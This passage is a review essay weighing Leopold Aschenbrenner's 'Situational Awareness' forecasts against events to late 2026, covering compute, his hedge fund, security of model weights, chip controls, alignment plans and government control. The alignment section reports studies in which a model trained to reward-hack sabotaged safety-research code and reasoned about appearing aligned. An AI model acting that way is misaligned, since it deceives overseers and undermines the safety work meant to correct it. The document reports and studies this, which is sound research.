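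In "AI #67", Mowshowitz reported a more practical objection from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that if GPT-4-level models had become ten times cheaper to train, there would be many more of them. Aschenbrenner's trend implied that they had become about that much cheaper by mid-2024. Aschenbrenner's most striking recent evidence was that Google charged 57 to 85 times less for Gemini 1.5 Flash than OpenAI had charged for the original GPT-4. But this evidence concerned the cost of running models, and he acknowledged that training costs might not have fallen as fast.

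Mowshowitz replied that few companies were as efficient or as well organised as OpenAI. Money was also an obstacle, since Aschenbrenner put the cost of the GPT-4 cluster at $500 million, and even a tenth of that is $50 million. More competitors did follow. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 on a fraction of the leading companies' budgets.

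The most detailed early criticism was Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published on the national security site Lawfare. He identified four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was as smart as a high-schooler, that models could reason, that data would not run short, and that researchers would stop models from making things up. He reported that the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and that GPT-4 was right less than 10% of the time in arithmetic with five-digit numbers.

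Kannegieter also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. A game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, but most real tasks have no such signal for a model to learn from. He thought the obstacles could be overcome, but not by 2027 through scale alone. In his view, even a ten-year delay would matter because it would remove the excuse for desperate measures and leave time for safety work.

### The investment fund

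Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecast, and argued that this called for closer scrutiny. In June 2024, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* had already added a "reality check" about his role as an AI investor. Aschenbrenner had ended the essay on computing clusters by hinting that shares in companies such as Nvidia were still too cheap.

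A financial interest does not make his numbers wrong, and readers can check many of them against public sources. An investor who acts on his own forecast stands to lose money if it is wrong. But share prices depend on what people believe, so he could profit from a persuasive forecast well before anyone knew whether it was true.

The fund, also called Situational Awareness, launched in July 2024 and had gained more than 1,000% by the summer of 2026. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that its assets then fell from $45 billion in early July to around $10 billion by the end of the month. The fund had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, and when chip stocks fell, it had to sell its leveraged stock bets to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026),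 published a day before Son's article, described it as a $24 billion fund and reported that it had also lost money betting against software companies such as Adobe.

Within a week, the fund made a new $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. It had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI investments before the market fell again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was considering trading with borrowed money again.

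The collapse is weak evidence about AGI. A fund with that much leverage can fail because prices fall for a month, even if its managers' view of the next three years is correct. Likewise, the earlier gains showed that investors had underestimated demand for the hardware, not that AGI would arrive by 2027.

### The record to December 2026

Aschenbrenner was most clearly right about models that think for longer. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, within four months of the essays, and other companies followed. Dubach is a little generous in crediting him with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist, since Aschenbrenner had just left OpenAI and noted in the essay that people were already working on the problem. But he was right about how much solving it would matter. He expected models to master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. Claude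 3 Opus scored about 60% at the time, and Dubach reports 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Aschenbrenner's account of where progress would come from has been less accurate. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025, found GPT-4.5 disappointing as a larger base model but unhobbling ahead of expectations. It asked whether he would be vindicated if AGI arrived by 2027 through unhobbling alone. His date would be right, but this would be little evidence for his method, because he could not quantify unhobbling. Progress after 2027 would also be harder to predict, since he thought the gains from unhobbling were probably finite.

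AI results in mathematics have made the claim that models cannot reason out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient approximation. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. In November, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). These results go well beyond Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would solve problems better than people with PhDs by 2025 or 2026.

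They do not show that AI can do a researcher's whole job. A computer can check a proof, which gives models the kind of clear signal that Kannegieter said most tasks lacked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) offers a more direct test. Of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. By type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to serve models to users.

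The rate doubled in seven months, but Aschenbrenner's automated researcher would work independently for weeks. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over and probably favour those they expect the agents to manage. The uneven results look most like the first stage of his slower timetable, in which capable AI engineers still have blind spots. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to Aschenbrenner's date.

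Outside forecasters expect a broader milestone to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century. Both groups answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

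These dates could be compatible with automated AI research by 2028, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the institute's milestone. They are much harder to reconcile with the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner predicted, because he expected superintelligence to automate the remaining intellectual work soon after it arrived.

The infrastructure forecasts have been accurate so far, but may not stay so. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* lists the largest AI data centre at 946 megawatts in June 2026, close to the gigawatt in Aschenbrenner's table. But it projects only about 1.7 gigawatts for January 2028, less than a twofold increase, while his trend requires nearly a sixfold increase over the same period to stay on course for the table's 10 gigawatts around 2028.

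A power shortfall at one site would not necessarily mean an equal shortfall in computing. Companies may be able to train a model across several sites, as Aschenbrenner mentioned. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* also found, using newer data, that a data centre of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about an order of magnitude larger than he had estimated.

Aschenbrenner was right that power would become a severe constraint, but too optimistic about how quickly gas could relieve it. Dubach reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines, three times as long as Aschenbrenner allowed for building a whole plant. Dubach also counts Aschenbrenner's remarks about the Marcellus gas field, around Pennsylvania, as a successful forecast. But the main projects cited are in Louisiana and West Texas, so they support his general point about gas but provide little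 evidence about the Marcellus.

Revenue is running close to Aschenbrenner's forecast, though the clearest case is Anthropic, a company he did not have in mind. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the previous quarter. If that growth continued, its revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion in the fourth quarter, about half a year after the date he suggested for giants such as Microsoft and Google. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

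The central forecast, that AI will be able to do all the work of an AI researcher, is not due until the end of 2027. The forecasts of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute and $1 trillion in annual AI investment have the same deadline. The 10-gigawatt cluster is forecast for about 2028, and the trillion-dollar cluster and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

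## Security, alignment and a government project: the proposals, the replies and events since

Aschenbrenner's forecast was the start of a longer argument about what the US government would do, and should do, as superintelligence approached. The later essays add five steps:

1. Spies can easily steal the secrets of frontier AI companies.
2. Whoever has superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage.
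3. China will therefore compete for it, and with stolen secrets it could catch up.
4. A US lead of a year or two would leave time to solve alignment, but a lead of a month or two would not.
5. Private companies cannot protect the secrets or be trusted with such a weapon, so the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, through what he called The Project.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, though he also called a government effort "the only sane" option. The prediction needs less support than the recommendation. Officials would probably step in if they believed that superintelligence was near and would decide wars, even if they were mistaken. The recommendation requires those beliefs to be true. It also requires that a lead would make alignment achievable, that the government would use the lead to work on alignment, and that no agreement with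 China could do better.

Zvi Mowshowitz examined which assumptions the essays' argument depended on. He thought nearly all of it required AI to soon become able to speed up its own development, though whether this happened in 2027 or 2029 made little difference. Weak security mattered less, since secure companies would only make the situation less urgent. He considered two assumptions both essential and doubtful: that alignment was a manageable engineering problem, and that the US and China could not reach a deal.

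### Protecting weights and secrets

*Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes between the theft of model weights and the theft of algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models. Weights would matter most once a model could do AI research, because a thief could immediately put copies of it to work. Algorithmic secrets mattered already. Aschenbrenner thought they could soon be as useful as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and an employee could explain many of them in a short conversation. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to score because a successful theft may never become public.

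Aschenbrenner had better evidence that security was poor. Google DeepMind's own safety framework put the company at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance of resisting the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme, a private company would probably lose its model weights if China made stealing them its top priority. He wanted data centres with no outside network connection, researchers working in secure rooms, and intensive vetting, which he thought only the government could provide.

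"AI #67" covered a fuller study of the problem, published shortly before. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government. The study identified 38 ways to attack a company's model weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of building a model. It cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with it.

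In Mowshowitz's summary, no single cheap fix exists and companies need many expensive layers of defence. He expected them to spend too little because much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people, so he wanted the government to require better security and help provide it. The call for government involvement was his own, since RAND had studied only what companies could do themselves.

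RAND had also considered weights easier to protect than methods. A frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice, and few people need the whole file. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 ways to steal a company's methods. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold a complete method, much as Aschenbrenner had proposed. RAND found that the lower levels of protection resemble ordinary good practice, and thought most frontier developers might already follow it. Stopping the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, and some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

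Companies seem to be far from that standard. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* puts most of them at level 2 or 3 of RAND's five levels for weights and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, that is drawing up a plan to reach it. One of the group's leaders said in a talk, *Security*, that the aim was to give US companies the option of level 5 within three years. Even if the work had begun when Aschenbrenner published, level 5 would arrive after his date for AGI on the five-year estimate and barely in time on the three-year plan.

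Strict security also slows safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that measures strong enough to stop state attackers would greatly slow it, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner answered that a country is better off working at 90% speed with its secrets intact than at full speed for its rivals' benefit, and that imposing security suddenly at the end would slow work even more. But the 10% loss was only an illustration, and the restrictions RAND describes for the top security levels could easily slow work by more than that.

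The two documents of 4 June conflict on leaks. The Right to Warn letter argued that staff should be free, as a last resort, to publish confidential information about risks. Situational Awareness counted the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages. A researcher inside The Project who thought the testing was too short would be much less free to say so than anyone in 2024, despite having more reason to.

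### Distillation and chips

The best-documented Chinese use of American models since 2024 is distillation, which does not require a break-in. A developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). A distilled model imitates some of the original's abilities, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original itself and can remove its safeguards.

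Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work called it one factor among several.

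Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese companies would draw on American work to catch up, but the measures he proposed would do little to stop them. Guards and isolated data centres protect a model's weights from theft, but distillation uses the model's outputs, which the company sells to the public. To prevent it, a company has to spot suspicious customers or restrict who can use its best models.

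He also underestimated how much chips would matter. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he praised US export controls but argued that China could get by with its own less advanced chips. Huawei's seemed to cost two to three times as much for the same performance, but he thought China could afford this because making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. China was also better placed on electricity, which he considered the tightest constraint, because in a decade it had added generating capacity about equal to the US total.

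In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and a few months later it let them resume. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Dubach cites this loosening as one way events differed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

The controls tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times'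 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If the sources are right, domestic chips are a much poorer substitute than Aschenbrenner supposed, and the US had a way to extend its lead without taking over any AI company.

### The plan for alignment

A lead is useful for safety only if developers know how to use the extra time. Aschenbrenner's plan in *IIIc. Superalignment* begins with models only somewhat more capable than people. Human raters would already struggle to judge these models' work, so he hoped to help them with AI assistants that point out errors and tools that detect lying from a model's internal activity. If developers could then trust these models, they would run millions of copies to work out how to align the next, more capable generation.

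Much of the first stage depends on generalisation, how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Aschenbrenner was optimistic because models trained on human ratings only in English also tended to behave well in French. He and colleagues at OpenAI had tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. The stronger model did better than its supervisor but fell well short of its full ability.

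He was much less confident about the second stage. The models would change quickly, people would have little time to make decisions, and alignment research might be harder to automate than other research because its progress is harder to measure. He therefore wanted extra defences in case alignment failed. One was to avoid, for as long as possible, training models by rewarding them for results over long periods, since models can get those results by lying and seeking power.

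Mowshowitz gave only a 20% chance that alignment was an ordinary engineering problem in Aschenbrenner's sense. He guessed that developers might have a 40% chance of solving it with several years of lead and the right attitude, and about a 10% chance with little time. He stressed that he held these numbers loosely. They support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead helps, but they also imply a 60% chance of failure even after winning the race, so they make a poor case for starting one.

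Experiments since then have supported parts of both views. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same point, began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned.

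Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent. A simpler fix, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked better. It cut other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model kept cheating. The study is evidence against expecting benign generalisation by default, and it bears out Aschenbrenner's warning about rewarding results. It also gives some support to his hope that simple methods could push generalisation in a good direction. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating, so the experiment is better evidence that such misbehaviour can happen than of how often it does.

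*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that good behaviour can spread too. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits, so a developer who trusted the test alone would have chosen the wrong method. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

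Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tried the second stage of the plan on a small scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is the most encouraging result for Aschenbrenner's plan so far, but the agents could measure each failure, and superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has learned to measure.

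Models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested them on 92 pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE* (August 2026). The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. For now, an automated alignment team would need people to choose its problems and judge its answers, and they would have the least time to do so in a fast intelligence explosion.

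### Winning the race or stopping it

Aschenbrenner compared the military effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead destroyed much of Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thought a few years' lead in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let a country disable its rival's nuclear weapons. Sam Harsimony, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, replied that a few years were too short to build the necessary equipment and that disabling the weapons in time was unrealistic. Mowshowitz agreed with Aschenbrenner and gave a 90% chance that even a few months' lead would be enough, if superintelligence was real. Neither could offer much evidence, because the answer depends on how fast superintelligence could turn designs into factories.

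Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because of the same advantage. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower had thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained it little. If a lead of months could decide a contest over superintelligence, a country could win it by cheating. He wanted the US to negotiate only once it was clearly going to win. It would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI.

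Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence might be 5 to 15 years away and that security was urgent. But he thought anyone who built it with current knowledge would probably kill everyone, so it made no difference who built it first. He wanted the US to lead an international ban. As a first step, countries could confine frontier development to a few computing clusters under common monitoring, with no exceptions for governments, so that they could later shut it all down.

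According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner answered that nobody could get such an agreement, and that it would not hold if they did. Bensinger replied that the alternative, The Project, was less realistic. It would need several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had produced few, from a bureaucracy that would have to avoid serious mistakes. A ban, he argued, would need governments to forbid something, which they do routinely.

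Both men assumed that governments would come to understand the danger. They differed mainly over how hard alignment is. If a two-year lead would probably be enough to solve it, a treaty that China might secretly break is the greater risk. But The Project ends in disaster, even if it secures that lead, if two years would probably not be enough.

Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought Aschenbrenner's path was too likely to end in catastrophe, but he put the chance that no good deal with China existed at about 60%, or 80% including the chance that one existed and governments failed to recognise it. He also pointed out that large computing clusters are hard to hide. Aschenbrenner's own forecasts support his critics here, because he expects clusters that use 10 gigawatts, which a country could hardly conceal. Verifying a deal would be harder if better algorithms let a much smaller cluster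 do the same work.

Mowshowitz's other complaint was that talk of an inevitable race could help cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, published in July 2024, makes this its main charge. It calls the essays "performative", arguing that they make the dangerous world they describe more likely by presenting AI as a contest between nations. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that countries had failed to remove earlier threats to humanity because they treated those threats as matters of national defence.

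Aschenbrenner argued in his defence that governments would notice superintelligence whatever he wrote, and that they had better have a couple of years to prepare. After reviewing a draft of Mowshowitz's analysis, he also clarified that he did not favour winning at any cost and thought a close race would almost certainly end badly. His influence on policy is hard to trace, but the US government has since allowed sales of the H200 to China, which it would hardly have done if it were following his essays.

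### How close the government has come

Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not soldiers occupying OpenAI. The leading companies would perhaps "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, and that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that courts, elections and military law had at least restrained governments for centuries, while OpenAI's special board had collapsed at its first test.

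Mowshowitz gave about a 70% chance of such a project if the timeline was right, but he doubted that an arrangement like Boeing's would put the government in charge. Government control alone would not protect the project from spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components in the project's data centres could contain hidden means of sabotage, and that moving the supply chain to the US would take years.

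*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a safer version of such a project, with risk thresholds beyond which development must stop and an emergency pause that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger. It also calls for formal channels for dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. These measures would partly resolve the conflict with the letter, since staff who could not go to the press would at least have some power to halt the work.

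The government has so far built nothing of this kind. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. AI companies are partners but keep their own models, staff and plans, and building superintelligence is not one of the order's goals.

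Officials have gone further in controlling releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

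These events fit Aschenbrenner's expectation that officials would act suddenly and that companies would comply "voluntarily", but they fall far short of The Project. The government can delay a finished model or take it off the market, but it does not decide what companies train, how much computing power they devote to alignment, or when they should stop. The companies still compete, and none has merged its research into a national effort. His prediction runs until 2028, so it has not yet failed.

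The powers already in use also lack the public checks he wanted. He suggested that the Senate confirm The Project's leaders, because Congress had known so little about the original Manhattan Project. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not say how the early-access arrangement works.
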